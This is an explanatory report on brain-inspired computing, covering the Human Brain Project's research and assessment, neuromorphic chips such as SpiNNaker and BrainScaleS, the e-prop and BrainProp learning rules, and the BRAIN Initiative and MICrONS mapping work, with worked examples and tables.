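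This theme's output is also difficult to separate from the rest. Pipa and colleagues found almost 150 journal articles on cognition on the project's website. In October 2015 the journal *Neuron* ran 15 articles on cognitive architectures, many by members of the subproject, according to the European Commission's *Human Brain Project "Cognitive Architectures" research covered in "NEURON" magazine* (2015).

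In slides for its funders, the Human Brain Project (2015) reported an early finding that people doing a new task based both their decisions and their confidence in them on nearly optimal calculations with probabilities. Suppose a woman sees a few marbles from a bag and has to judge whether it holds mostly red or mostly blue ones. If her confidence is accurate, she will be right about 80 percent of the times when she feels 80 percent sure. This finding is useful because an animal needs to judge how far to trust what it has learned, but it doesn't explain why anyone wants one thing rather than another.

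The EU also funded a separate project closer to that question, probably run by Pessiglione's own group. According to CORDIS, it studied how the brain assigns learned values to objects and actions. The researchers planned to find out how these values depend on the size, probability, delay and cost of a reward, and how learning and other people change them. They planned to combine experiments on people with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. Some of what the motivation theme promised would therefore probably have happened without the Human Brain Project.

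The restructuring ended the theme. None of the nine topics suggested in the 2015 call had motivation or reward in its title, although one covered decision making. The description of another topic, on how brain chemicals such as dopamine affect the cortex, mentions motivation and reward only as examples of things that briefly change the state of the whole brain. Applicants could propose other subjects, so the project had not excluded motivation. But it wanted research that would use its platforms and produce simulations, and its most detailed model of the cortex did not include dopamine.

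Many suitable applicants were also angry with the project. Pessiglione and at least nine others of the 33 work-package leaders and investigators listed under Dehaene's subproject had signed the open letter. Peter Dayan, who helped develop the theory that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, had signed it too, as had Ray Dolan and Matthew Rushworth, who also study how brains learn from reward. The signatories had promised only to stay out of partnering projects, so they could have answered the 2015 call, but they had little reason to trust the project.

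Later phases never restored motivation as a research theme. Pipa and colleagues' list of the mental functions that the project studied after the restructuring includes consciousness, sleep, perception and several kinds of memory, but not motivation or reward. Some researchers did use reward as a tool. In BrainProp, for example, the experimenters decided what to reward, and a learning rule adjusted a network's connections according to how far the reward differed from the network's prediction.

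### How a model rat decides where to go next

Near its end, the project combined its tools in six demonstrations called Showcases. The first two simulated aging and epileptic brains, the next two dealt with states of consciousness and with recognizing objects and scenes, and the last two dealt with movement and other cognitive functions. Showcase 5 came closest to the topic of goals. One part was a simulated human-like hand trained to turn objects, and the other was Toon Van de Maele and colleagues' model of how two brain regions work together when a rat has to remember where to go next.

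The rat is in a maze with three arms and gets food if it visits them in the order center, left, center, right, and so on. In the center arm, it sees nothing that indicates which side comes next, so it has to remember which side it visited last.

The model has two layers. The lower one represents the hippocampus and learns a map of the maze. The upper one represents the prefrontal cortex and learns a map of the task, meaning the order in which the arms provide food. For example, when the simulated rat has just come from the left arm to the center, the upper layer infers that the right arm is next and passes this to the lower layer as a destination. The lower layer plans the route, and when the rat arrives, the upper layer moves to the next step. When Van de Maele and colleagues disrupted communication between the layers, the model performed worse, as rats do when experimenters disrupt the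 link between the two regions.

The model chooses its actions by *active inference*, a theory that treats wanting something as a kind of expecting it. The modeler gives every outcome o a number P(o), which is high for outcomes the agent should seek. The agent then gives each plan a score and picks the plan with the lowest:

score = −[the sum, over all outcomes, of (chance of o under the plan) × ln P(o)] − information gained

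Suppose P is 0.9 for food and 0.1 for no food. The rat knows from long experience that one arm has food 80 percent of the time, so going there would teach it nothing. That arm's score is −(0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1), or about 0.54. A second arm is new, and as far as the rat knows, it is equally likely to have food always or never. The first part of its score is worse, at 1.20, but one visit would show the rat which possibility is true. Because the two are equally likely, that information is worth ln 2, or 0.69, which is subtracted from the score. The total is 0.51, lower than the first arm's score, so the rat tries the new arm.

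The same formula therefore produces both food-seeking and a form of curiosity. It also produces something that deserves to be called a goal, because the model represents a place where it isn't and acts to reach it. The model learned the order of the arms without anyone writing in "right arm next", but the modeler did write in P, which is the source of the liking for food. If P gave a high number to cold drafts, the same rat would learn to go to the draftiest arm. Van de Maele and colleagues offer a plausible account of how a brain turns a lasting want into its next destination. The theme that the project dropped might have studied where such wants come from.

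### Bodies for brain models

Markram had hoped to put a simulated rat brain into a robot. The project's Neurorobotics Platform let researchers try something similar without building a robot. It runs a brain model with a simulated body in a simulated room. At each short step, the software turns what the body's sensors detect into input for the model neurons. It then calculates the neurons' response, converts it into commands for the joints, and updates the positions of the body and the objects around it. The next input therefore depends on what the model has just done, as it does for an animal. Researchers can also replace the simulated body with a real robot, or the simulated brain with a neuromorphic chip.

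This was a sensible answer to the complaint that Blue Brain's simulated tissue had no task to perform. Researchers used the platform or related tools to build some capable systems. A model of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, controlled a robot arm despite unpredictable signal delays. Another model, MultiPredNet, learned to combine vision and touch by predicting what each would detect. Researchers trained the simulated hand in Showcase 5 by reinforcement learning, using software called AngoraPy.

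In all these cases, the researchers chose the task. The hand turned objects because its programmers rewarded it for doing so. The platform would have suited an experiment on motives, such as one in which a simulated animal ran low on energy and had to learn how to respond. Doya's group ran this kind of experiment with much simpler animals and without a large European budget. Pipa and colleagues describe no such experiment in the Human Brain Project.

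They also thought that the project had only partly connected its robots to its research on brain networks and cognition, and that it had no overall strategy for robotics. Viktor Jirsa, a member of the project's board, said in 2023 that neurorobotics still had "zero link" to the group working on patients.

### The ten-year assessment

The Commission published its final assessment of the project, by Pipa and colleagues, in October 2024. According to Helmholtz's *Successful Pioneering Work* (2024), the panel of independent scientists found that the project had a lasting impact on brain research. Amunts was glad that the project's success was "now also being recognised from the outside", according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*.

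The panel had close links to the project. The Commission department responsible for the project appointed the panel's five members, who had all taken part in earlier project reviews, and Commission officials assisted them. Much of their evidence came from the project's own reports and brochures and from interviews with people in the consortium. The panel names three of these people as examples, including Amunts. It mentions no interviews with scientists who had left in protest or with outside users of EBRAINS.

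Pipa and colleagues most strongly praise the brain atlas, EBRAINS and the personalized models of epileptic brains. The atlas has over 200 maps of areas in the human brain, based on the arrangement of cells in tissue from several people, and researchers can link other data to it. The epilepsy models combine a patient's brain scans with recordings of seizures to estimate where the seizures start, so that surgeons know what to remove. This could be very valuable. Pipa and colleagues call the method "validated" by a clinical trial, but add in the next sentence that its results are still to come.

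The panel also credited the project with work that began earlier. It listed 12 patents linked to the project, but these cover only nine inventions because some appear once for each country. One of the nine is a method for detecting consciousness, and its US patent dates from June 2013, four months before the project started. The project's own slides also list BigBrain, a detailed three-dimensional reconstruction of one human brain, among the first year's achievements, although *Science* published it in June 2013. The project did not produce the method or BigBrain, though it may well have helped researchers develop them further.

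The panel counted publications, companies, users and training events, and reported that the project had exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. It did not report how far, if at all, the project fell short on the other six. It compared Europe with other regions on public spending and patents, but not on what each euro of research produced. The most useful comparison would have been with ordinary grants to individual laboratories, because the signatories of the open letter wanted the Commission to spend the money that way. Bader and colleagues attempted a similar, though flawed, comparison for the US BRAIN Initiative. Pipa and colleagues did not, so although their assessment is good evidence of what the project produced, it does little to show that the project was worth the cost.

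The panel's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise, because a panel with these ties had little reason to exaggerate the project's faults. It found that the early research on cognition brought "no major breakthroughs", mainly because the researchers failed to use the project's other resources. The later research was better connected to the rest of the project, but the project's whole-brain models still could not represent processes such as cognition.

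The panel also criticized the work on AI. It was fragmented and had little direct impact on the applications the project had hoped for, and few of its products had reached EBRAINS or realistic tests. This is hard to reconcile with the panel's summary, which refers to "remarkable advances" in AI. The detailed chapter is more believable, since it names the methods and explains the problem. Small groups from different fields struggled to work together and ran separate studies. Many of the results appeared in good journals, so the weakness was in the program more than in the individual papers.

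Pipa and colleagues also point out that the original proposal did not mention AI. Its writers were still interested in intelligent machines, since they promised brain-like computers and wanted eventually to emulate the brain's abilities. They wrote the proposal in 2012, when a trained artificial neural network won a major image-recognition competition by a wide margin, which led many researchers to take up the method. The Human Brain Project had chosen a different approach and added AI to its plans later.

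### The cost, and EBRAINS in 2026

The EU almost certainly paid €406 million of the project's €607 million, as Scientific American reported. Pipa and colleagues say it paid the whole sum. The project's closing announcement, which the World Federation of Neurology published as *Among the project's highlight achievements are a three-dimensional, digital atlas* (2023), gives €607 million as the "total budget".

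The smaller figure also fits the project's plans. Slides from 2015 list EU contributions of €54 million, €89 million, €88 million and €150 million for the four phases that took place. The EU later paid €25 million towards supercomputing for EBRAINS, which brings the total to €406 million. A fifth phase, with another €100 million, would have run until 2025 but never happened.

The original plan was for the EU and its partners to pay €500 million each. The EU paid about four-fifths of its half, and all other funders together paid about €201 million, or two-fifths of theirs. The boycott may have contributed to the shortfall, but national agencies were already reluctant to join as partners, according to Research Professional News.

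EBRAINS is the main lasting result of the project's funding. It opened in 2019 and joined the official European roadmap for research facilities in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 10,000 users and about 160 tools, including the atlases, simulation programs and access to supercomputers. The human brain atlas had about 1,500 different users a month, which is respectable for a specialized scientific tool but small compared with the project's ambitions. John Ngai, who directs the US BRAIN Initiative at the NIH and had no stake in EBRAINS, called it valuable. Similar services exist elsewhere, but on a smaller scale.

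Funding for EBRAINS has been less secure. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep it running, then reopened the call in June and eventually awarded the money. The grant began in January 2024, after the Human Brain Project had ended, and as of December 2026 is in its last weeks. To continue at the same scale, EBRAINS needs more public money or paying users. Pipa and colleagues expected it to rely more on private investment, and thought it would have to become easier to use before businesses would depend on it.

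## Brain-like chips and brain-like learning rules

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The supercomputer El Capitan uses roughly 30 million and is still too slow to simulate a human brain in real time at Blue Brain's level of detail. Engineers who build neuromorphic (brain-like) chips hope to close some of this gap by copying how the brain handles signals. DARPA and the EU both paid for such machines, and Intel built its own. The machines also needed a way to learn, so researchers looked for learning rules that would suit both a chip and a brain.

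### Where the savings should come from

An ordinary computer keeps its processor and main memory apart, so the processor has to fetch each weight before using it. On chips made around 2014, fetching a number from a separate memory chip took more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. In the brain, a synapse both stores its strength and applies it. Neuromorphic chips imitate this by placing small memories next to the circuits that use them.

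Neurons also send signals only when their input is strong enough. Suppose a network has 1,000 units, each with 1,000 connections. An ordinary artificial network passes a number along every connection at every step, which takes a million multiplications. In a spiking network, whose units communicate by brief pulses, a silent neuron requires almost no work. If 1 percent of the neurons fire, only 10,000 connections carry a pulse. Each of those connections also takes less work, because a pulse is either present or absent and the receiving neuron can add the connection's weight without multiplying.

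These savings shrink if many neurons fire at once. They also depend on which chip is used for comparison. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, and a GPU can fetch a weight once and use it for a batch of a hundred examples. Neuromorphic chips are therefore most promising in devices that must respond to single events as they arrive, such as a hearing aid that detects speech, and much less useful in data centers that handle thousands of requests together.

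### One spiking neuron, step by step

Most neuromorphic chips use a far simpler neuron than Blue Brain's, with a single voltage, v. At each step, some of the voltage leaks away and arriving pulses add to it:

v(next) = α × v(now) + weights of the arriving pulses − threshold, if the neuron has just fired

Suppose the threshold is 1 and α is 0.9, so a tenth of the voltage leaks away at each step. The neuron receives pulses from neuron A through a synapse with weight 0.5, and from neuron B through one with weight 0.3.

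| Step | Pulses arriving | Left after the leak | Added or removed | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | None | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | A and B | 0.405 | +0.8 | 1.205: the neuron fires |
| 4 | None | 1.085 | −1 (reset) | 0.085 |

At step 3 the voltage passes the threshold, and the neuron sends a pulse to every neuron it connects to. The reset then brings the voltage back down. Without the pulse at step 1, the voltage at step 3 would have reached only 0.8, and the neuron would not have sent a pulse. So the neuron's response depends on when pulses arrive as well as how many there are.

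### Four machines

DARPA's SyNAPSE program began in 2008, and IBM, its best-known contractor, received about $53 million. IBM presented the resulting chip, TrueNorth, in 2014. It has a million neurons and 256 million synapses, built as digital circuits in 4,096 small cores, and typically uses about 70 milliwatts. IBM's long-term target was a system with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would run on one kilowatt. Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would meet the target for neurons and use about 700 watts, not counting the equipment to connect them, but would have only a fortieth of the target number of synapses.

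SyNAPSE stands for "Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics", but TrueNorth was neither adaptive nor plastic, because it could not change its own synapses. IBM's researchers trained networks on ordinary computers and copied the finished weights to the chip. DARPA got a very efficient device for running trained networks, which was only part of what it had asked for. IBM's later NorthPole chip (2023) kept the memory close to the computing circuits but dropped the pulses.

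SpiNNaker, from Steve Furber's group at the University of Manchester, simulates neurons in software instead of building them as circuits. It has about a million small processors of a type common in phones. Each runs the neuron equation, and a special network carries the pulses between them. *Event-Based Vision at the Edge* explains that neurons built as circuits use less power, but that researchers can reprogram software to try out new ideas.

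SpiNNaker ran a well-known model of a square millimeter of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and about 285 million synapses, at the speed of real tissue. *Application of Event Cameras and Neuromorphic Computing to VSLAM* reports that SpiNNaker outperformed GPU simulations. According to Pipa and colleagues, groups using supercomputers and GPUs later achieved similar results, though with much newer technology. SpiNNaker's design was good for its age, but conventional chips improve quickly enough to overtake a specialized machine that takes ten years to build.

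BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, uses analog circuits that behave like neurons. A capacitor holds each neuron's voltage, and the charge physically leaks away. Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022) write in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* that "no differential equation gets solved" while the network runs. The components are so small that the circuits run about 10,000 times faster than a brain and get through a day of brain activity in under nine seconds. This speed would be valuable for studying learning or development, which take days or years.

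Schmidt, Montes and colleagues (2023), in *From Clean Room to Machine Room*, describe how they put the first version into operation. The engineers left each 20-centimeter silicon wafer whole, instead of cutting it into separate chips, and connected the 384 chips on it. Each chip has 512 neurons, which makes 196,608 per wafer. Each neuron has up to 220 synapses, so a wafer has up to about 43 million. Pipa and colleagues give figures of 512 neurons and 115,000 synapses for a whole module, but those figures fit a single chip. The Heidelberg machine room has 20 modules with one wafer each.

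Neurons in the cortex typically have thousands of synapses, while each neuron circuit on the wafer has 220. The engineers can join up to 64 circuits into one neuron with 14,080 synapses, but then a wafer has room for only 3,072 neurons. Two analog circuits with the same design also behave slightly differently, and a stored setting varies a little each time the machine writes it. Schmidt and colleagues therefore had to calibrate the circuits and switch off faulty ones. They then ran a chain of neuron groups across a wafer, with each group's pulses setting off the next group. It was the largest network that anyone had run on analog neurons with individual synapses. This was an engineering achievement, although passing pulses along a chain is not useful in itself.

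Intel funded its own chip, Loihi, and unveiled it in 2018. Loihi has 128 cores of digital neurons and, unlike TrueNorth, can learn. According to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), users can program the learning rules that each core applies. Loihi 2 followed in 2021. In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and 1.15 billion neurons, which overtook SpiNNaker as the largest neuromorphic system.

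| System | Kind of neuron | Size | Speed compared with a brain | Power | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | Digital circuit | 1 million neurons per chip | Same | About 0.07 watts per chip | DARPA and IBM |
| SpiNNaker | Software | About 1 million processors, 18 per chip | Same | About 1 watt per chip | British research funding, then the Human Brain Project |
| BrainScaleS, first version | Analog circuit | 196,608 neurons per wafer | 10,000 times faster | Up to about 1,800 watts per wafer module | EU projects, including the Human Brain Project, and German funders |
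| Loihi | Digital circuit | About 131,000 neurons per chip | Same or faster | Around 1 watt or less per chip | Intel |

The figure for BrainScaleS is the most that its main power supply can deliver, not a measurement. It makes the machine look less efficient than it is, because the machine simulates almost three hours of brain activity every second. Per neuron and per second of brain activity, it uses at most 900 nanojoules (billionths of a joule), compared with about 70 for TrueNorth. A human brain uses about 0.23, even though its neurons have many more synapses.

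Both of the Human Brain Project's machines began outside the project. SpiNNaker started with British funding, and *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) traces the wafer system to two earlier EU projects, FACETS and BrainScaleS. Pipa and colleagues say that the Human Brain Project mainly paid for the software that made both machines available as services to outside scientists. It also supported their successors, SpiNNaker2 and BrainScaleS-2. SpiNNaker2 has 152 faster processors per chip. BrainScaleS-2 is a single chip with 512 neurons that runs 1,000 times faster than a brain and has built-in processors that adjust the synapses while the network runs.

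The project has a good claim to credit for the open services, since no company offered anything similar. Its claim to credit for the hardware is weaker, because Intel was willing to pay for its own neuromorphic chip, Loihi, though it was not trying to model the brain.

### Why a spiking network is hard to train

Engineers train most neural networks by backpropagation. The computer compares the network's output with the right answer and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error.

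Brains and many spiking networks have loops, so a neuron's output can later affect its own activity. To train such a network, the computer has to store the state of every neuron at every step, wait until the end, and then work backwards through both time and the network. A one-second recording in one-millisecond steps requires a thousand stored states per neuron. The brain is very unlikely to learn this way, since it would need a complete record of its recent activity and a way to replay it in reverse. This method also suits small chips poorly because their memory is limited.

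Pulses also make it difficult to use backpropagation, which calculates how the output would change if a weight were slightly larger. Because a neuron either fires or doesn't, the output usually wouldn't change at all. Researchers get around this by treating the neuron's response as if it changed smoothly when the voltage is near the threshold.

### e-prop: a learning signal times a local trace

Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2019), in *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time*, found a way to rearrange the calculation so that most of it runs forwards. They called the resulting rule e-prop. For the synapse from one neuron to another, it is:

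change in weight = −η × [L(1) × e(1) + L(2) × e(2) + … ]

The sum has one term for each time step, and η is a small number that sets the size of each correction. The *eligibility trace*, e, measures how much a slightly stronger synapse would have helped the receiving neuron fire. The *learning signal*, L, measures whether that neuron should have fired more or less.

The trace needs only information that is available at the synapse:

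e = (recent pulses from the sending neuron) × (closeness of the receiving neuron's voltage to its threshold)

The count of recent pulses fades at the same rate as the voltage, by a tenth at each step in the example above. For a threshold of 1, closeness is 0.3 × (1 − |v − 1|), or zero if that is negative. In the brain, calcium or certain enzymes in the synapse could serve as the trace.

The learning signal comes from outside the synapse. It adds up the current errors at the network's outputs, each multiplied by a feedback weight B for the neuron in question:

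L = B₁ × (output 1 − target 1) + B₂ × (output 2 − target 2) + …

In *symmetric* e-prop, each B is a copy of the weight from the neuron to that output. A brain would have trouble keeping such copies accurate, so Bellec and colleagues also tried *random* e-prop, where each B is a fixed random number.

Suppose the neuron in the earlier table feeds an output that should have been 1 at step 3 but was only 0.2, and there was no error at the other steps. With a B of 0.5, the learning signal is 0.5 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.4. Neuron A sent a pulse at step 3 and another at step 1 that has faded to 0.81, so its count is 1.81. The closeness is 0.3 × (1 − 0.205), or about 0.24, which makes the trace about 0.43. If η is 0.1, the weight from A rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.43, or about 0.017. The weight from B rises by about 0.010, because B sent only one pulse. (The full rule also smooths the trace when the output itself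 changes gradually.)

The formula would give exactly the same answer as backpropagation if the learning signal included every effect of a neuron's firing on later errors. Nobody can know those effects at the time, so e-prop uses only the current error. It therefore misses cases where a neuron affects a later error by making other neurons fire, but it still accounts for lasting changes inside the neuron.

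A neuron's voltage typically fades within 20 milliseconds, leaving no usable trace a second later. In *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020) used neurons whose threshold rises each time they fire and takes up to several seconds to fall back. Such neurons make up about 20 percent of those in the mouse visual cortex and 40 percent in the human frontal lobe. Their slow recovery lengthens the eligibility trace, so an error can still correct a synapse that was active much earlier.

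One test of e-prop used a simulated rodent that ran along a corridor and saw signs on its left and right. At the end it had to turn towards the side with more signs. Each trial lasted 2.25 seconds, and the learning signal was zero until the last 0.15 seconds, long after the signs had gone. The network learned the task with e-prop, but somewhat more slowly than with backpropagation. A network without adapting neurons failed with either method.

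### How close it comes to backpropagation

Bellec and colleagues compared the rules on TIMIT, a standard set of recorded sentences in which a network has to identify speech sounds.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training only the output weights | 52.9% |
| Random e-prop | 62.9% |
| Symmetric e-prop | 65.1% |
| Backpropagation through time | 67.1% |
| Best conventional network with loops, trained by backpropagation | 70.4% |

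Compared with training only the output weights, random e-prop achieved about 70 percent of the improvement that backpropagation did, and symmetric e-prop about 86 percent. That is impressive for rules that don't send errors backward through time. In a version of the task from the 2020 paper, no neuron fired more than 12 times a second, which is sparse enough for the network to benefit from neuromorphic hardware.

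Another experiment tested whether every neuron needs its own learning signal. A network of 600 neurons had to produce three wavy lines at once. With random e-prop, which gives each neuron its own signal, the error was 0.011. When all the neurons received the same signal, the error rose to 0.485. This counts against theories in which dopamine delivers the same signal throughout the brain, and Bellec and colleagues point to evidence that dopamine neurons send different signals to different targets.

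The gap between e-prop and backpropagation can be much wider on other tasks. When Bellec and colleagues put extra layers of neurons between the network and its outputs in the corridor task, backpropagation still learned it but symmetric e-prop did not. Random e-prop may avoid this failure because it sends its signals directly to every neuron. But similar random feedback had already performed worse than backpropagation on difficult image tasks in deep networks without loops, and they expected random e-prop to have the same weakness. Difficulty with extra layers matters for AI because the most capable networks have many layers.

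### e-prop on a chip

In *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2*, Rostami, Vogginger and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognize spoken commands. The Human Brain Project partly funded the work. The network had 120 neurons with looping connections and about 25,000 weights, and ran on 12 processors of a prototype SpiNNaker 2 chip. It learned from scratch as recordings arrived one at a time, and reached 91.12 percent accuracy on 12 categories of sound, almost the same as in ordinary software.

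Rostami and colleagues estimated that a finished SpiNNaker2 chip would use 55 kilojoules for this training, compared with 646 for an Nvidia V100 GPU, a twelvefold saving. The GPU's figure was measured, but the chip's is a rough estimate based on the power that one processor used on a different task. The chip would also need 24 days for training that took the GPU two hours.

Training took about 300 times as long on SpiNNaker2 as on the GPU, mostly because the GPU worked on 100 recordings at once. The GPU would have needed about 17 days to process them one at a time. A device that learns from its owner's voice as the owner speaks can't process recordings in batches, so SpiNNaker2 is a serious competitor for that use. For training on a stored collection, few people would accept the longer wait to save energy.

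The experiment also weakened the argument that e-prop needs less memory. It needs less than backpropagation in networks of the same size, but it takes more neurons to reach the same accuracy. Rostami and colleagues calculated that 360 neurons with e-prop would do about as well as 256 with backpropagation. For recordings of 100 time steps, the e-prop network would need 4.3 megabytes and the backpropagation network 2.7. E-prop would need less memory only for recordings longer than about 600 steps. They also list a conventional network without pulses that reached 94.4 percent and needed about as much memory for training as their own.

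Other groups have run e-prop on the first SpiNNaker, though without loops in the network, and in simplified form on a small chip called ReckOn. In 2020 Bellec and colleagues thought backpropagation through time was out of reach for neuromorphic hardware. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes a version of backpropagation, adapted to pulses, running on SpiNNaker2. If chips can use backpropagation, engineers have less need for an approximation like e-prop, though neuroscientists still need a rule that a brain could follow.

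### Neuromorphic hardware and mainstream AI in 2026

The leading AI models of 2026 learn by backpropagation on GPUs and similar chips, as far as their developers have disclosed. This includes training by reward, where the reward determines the error to reduce and backpropagation calculates how to change the weights. No leading model is known to use e-prop, BrainProp or another brain-like rule. Such rules might still work at a large scale, because nobody has spent comparable sums on trying them. But data centers have enough memory for the exact calculation, so developers have little reason to accept an approximation.

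Neuromorphic machines are still used mainly for research. SpiNNcloud Systems, which grew out of the Technical University of Dresden, sells SpiNNaker2 and has run pilot projects with BMW and Infineon. Its announced customers include Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and Leipzig University, which ordered a machine with more than 650,000 processors to search for new drugs. These sales to research institutions don't yet show that ordinary businesses want the technology. A few other companies, such as BrainChip and Innatera, sell small chips for sensors that monitor sound or images continuously on very little power.

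Low power alone has not been enough to get neuromorphic chips into medical implants, which should be an ideal use for them. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (Hwang, Falcone and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where an epilepsy specialist described implants that detect seizures and respond with electrical stimulation. The implants have batteries that last about four years, but so little processing power that they typically save only five minutes of recordings a day. Researchers have demonstrated seizure prediction on TrueNorth, yet American epilepsy clinics rarely use neuromorphic technology. Another speaker said the technology still had to be proven against ordinary signal processing and on measures that matter to patients.

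### Who supplies the target?

The e-prop formula contains a target for each output, and the rule works equally well whatever the target is. A network that learns to recognize the word "stop" would learn just as easily to label it "go" if the researchers swapped the labels.

BrainProp, the Human Brain Project's rule for learning from reward, doesn't need a right answer for every output. Isabella Pozzi, Sander Bohté and Pieter Roelfsema published it in 2020. The network chooses one output, for example "cat", and finds out only whether it was right. Feedback connections then mark the neurons that contributed to that choice, and their synapses change by this formula:

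change in weight = η × (reward − expected reward) × feedback from the chosen output × local activity

BrainProp amounts to backpropagation for one output at a time. In tests on images, it was about as accurate as ordinary backpropagation but took up to 3.5 times as long to train. It is a good answer to the objection that brains have no teacher to correct every neuron, though someone must still decide which answers earn a reward.

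Bellec and colleagues also made a version of e-prop that learns from reward, and tested it on Atari video games. In *Fishing Derby*, the player has to catch fish while keeping them away from a shark. The network learned to collect fish and to evade the shark, and switched between the two as the situation required. It learned to avoid the shark only because of how the game was scored.

In their 2019 work, Bellec and colleagues also let the learning signals themselves improve. A second network sent these signals to the one that controlled a simulated arm. A slower training process adjusted the second network over many different movements, until the arm could copy a new movement after a single attempt. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* later applied a similar method to arm movements with an experimental kind of memory chip. Evolution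 may have shaped the brain's learning signals much as it shaped the rewards of Doya's simulated animals. But in Bellec's simulation, the researchers chose the goal of the slower process, which was to keep the tip of the arm close to a path they had drawn.

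## Wiring diagrams and mass recordings: the BRAIN Initiative and MICrONS

The designers of neuromorphic chips worked from what neuroscientists already knew about neurons, but neuroscientists knew little about the circuits that neurons form. Two American programs, the BRAIN Initiative and MICrONS, aimed to work out what these circuits compute by recording thousands of neurons at once and mapping the connections between them. Engineers could then build the same computations into machines, though only MICrONS promised to do this.

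The BRAIN Initiative grew out of a 2011 meeting of about 25 researchers at an English country house. In the last session, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste proposed new technology to record "every spike from every neuron" in a circuit (Yuste 2017, *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*). A spike is the pulse a neuron sends when it fires. President Obama took up the idea in 2013, and many neuroscientists first heard of it in his State of the Union address. Bill Newsome, who co-chaired the planning committee, told Weiler in *The BRAIN Initiative* that he had feared the job "might just be a fool's errand".

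### Seven priorities, none of them AI

Newsome compared neuroscientists to an electrical engineer working out how an unfamiliar instrument works. The engineer needs a list of parts, a circuit diagram, a way to measure the signals, a way to change them, and a theory of what the instrument does. The first five priorities in the NIH plan closely matched this list: identify the types of brain cell, map their connections at several scales, record neural activity, change that activity to test cause and effect, and find general principles. The sixth was research on the human brain, and the seventh was to combine all this into an account of how the brain works.

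The initiative spent roughly $4 billion on more than 1,500 projects in its first ten years, according to Weiler. The part closest to AI, which funded theories, models and mathematical methods, received $65 million. That was 7 percent of the money for the circuits programs and less than 2 percent of the initiative's total spending. That part's most popular products include software that helps researchers extract the activity of single neurons from microscope videos, and in this work AI was mainly a tool for studying brains.

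The initiative did well on most of the engineer's list. Newsome recalled that a scientist used to record one cell at a time and might have 200 or 300 after a year. Laboratories now record thousands in one experiment, and one group has reported a million. Other teams cataloged the cell types of the whole mouse brain. Nobody yet has a theory of how the brain works, which was the last item on the list.

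### How MICrONS mapped a cubic millimeter

IARPA started MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) in 2016 and reportedly spent about $100 million on it. IARPA's hypothesis was that the cortex repeats similar circuits many times, so studying one small piece in detail would reveal computing steps that engineers could reuse. The teams were supposed to build these steps into machine learning systems and test them on tasks such as recognizing a new kind of object after a single example. Neural networks of the time usually needed thousands of examples to do this.

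Three groups of laboratories won contracts. The group made up of Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton University produced the main dataset from one mouse.

1. **Record.** The mouse's neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. The mouse stood on a treadmill and watched film clips and computer-generated patterns while a microscope recorded its visual cortex. Over several days the researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons.
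2. **Slice.** They removed about a cubic millimeter of this tissue and cut it into more than 25,000 slices, each about 40 nanometers thick.
3. **Image.** Electron microscopes photographed the slices for about six months.
4. **Trace.** Artificial neural networks followed each fiber from slice to slice and marked the synapses. People then corrected some of the mistakes, such as two neurons that the software had joined into one.
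5. **Match.** Blood vessels show up in both the live recordings and the slices. The researchers used them as landmarks to find the same neuron in both.

The MICrONS Consortium published the results in *Nature* in April 2025. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. Blue Brain's block of rat cortex was about a third as large, and its builders had to infer most of the connections from general rules, whereas MICrONS observed its connections.

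The dataset still falls well short of what Yuste hoped for. The glow rises and fades much more slowly than a spike, so the recordings show roughly how active a neuron was but not each spike. People have also thoroughly checked the tracings of only a small fraction of the neurons. This matters most for the long outgoing fibers, where one tracing error can remove or add hundreds of connections.

### The digital twin

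A digital twin is a model trained on recordings from a brain to predict that brain's responses. Andreas Tolias, one of the leaders of MICrONS, built one from recordings of mice watching hours of action movies, according to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) described its design in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*.

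One part of the model uses the position of the mouse's eye to work out what the mouse saw. Another takes account of its running speed and the size of its pupils, because an alert mouse responds differently to the same picture. The largest part, the core, turns the video into features such as moving edges, and it is the same for every mouse. The last part fits the model to each neuron:

predicted activity = f(w₁ × feature 1 at (x, y) + w₂ × feature 2 at (x, y) + …)

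Here (x, y) is the place in the mouse's view that the neuron responds to, and the weights w determine how strongly each feature excites it. A neuron that responds most strongly to edges moving upward on the left of the screen would have a position on the left and a large weight for upward-moving edges.

The researchers trained the core on eight mice and reused it for others. For each new mouse, they had to fit only the remaining parts, which takes much less recording time than fitting everything from the start.

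They tested the twin by comparing its predictions with recordings it had not seen. A neuron never responds identically to the same clip, so no model can predict its responses perfectly. The score therefore divides the model's correlation with the neuron's activity by the highest correlation this variation allows. If that limit were 0.5, a model that reached 0.35 would score 0.7. The twin scored higher than earlier models. It also predicted responses to still images, drifting patterns and moving dots, although its core had learned only from natural film clips. This is good evidence that it had captured something general about how these neurons respond.

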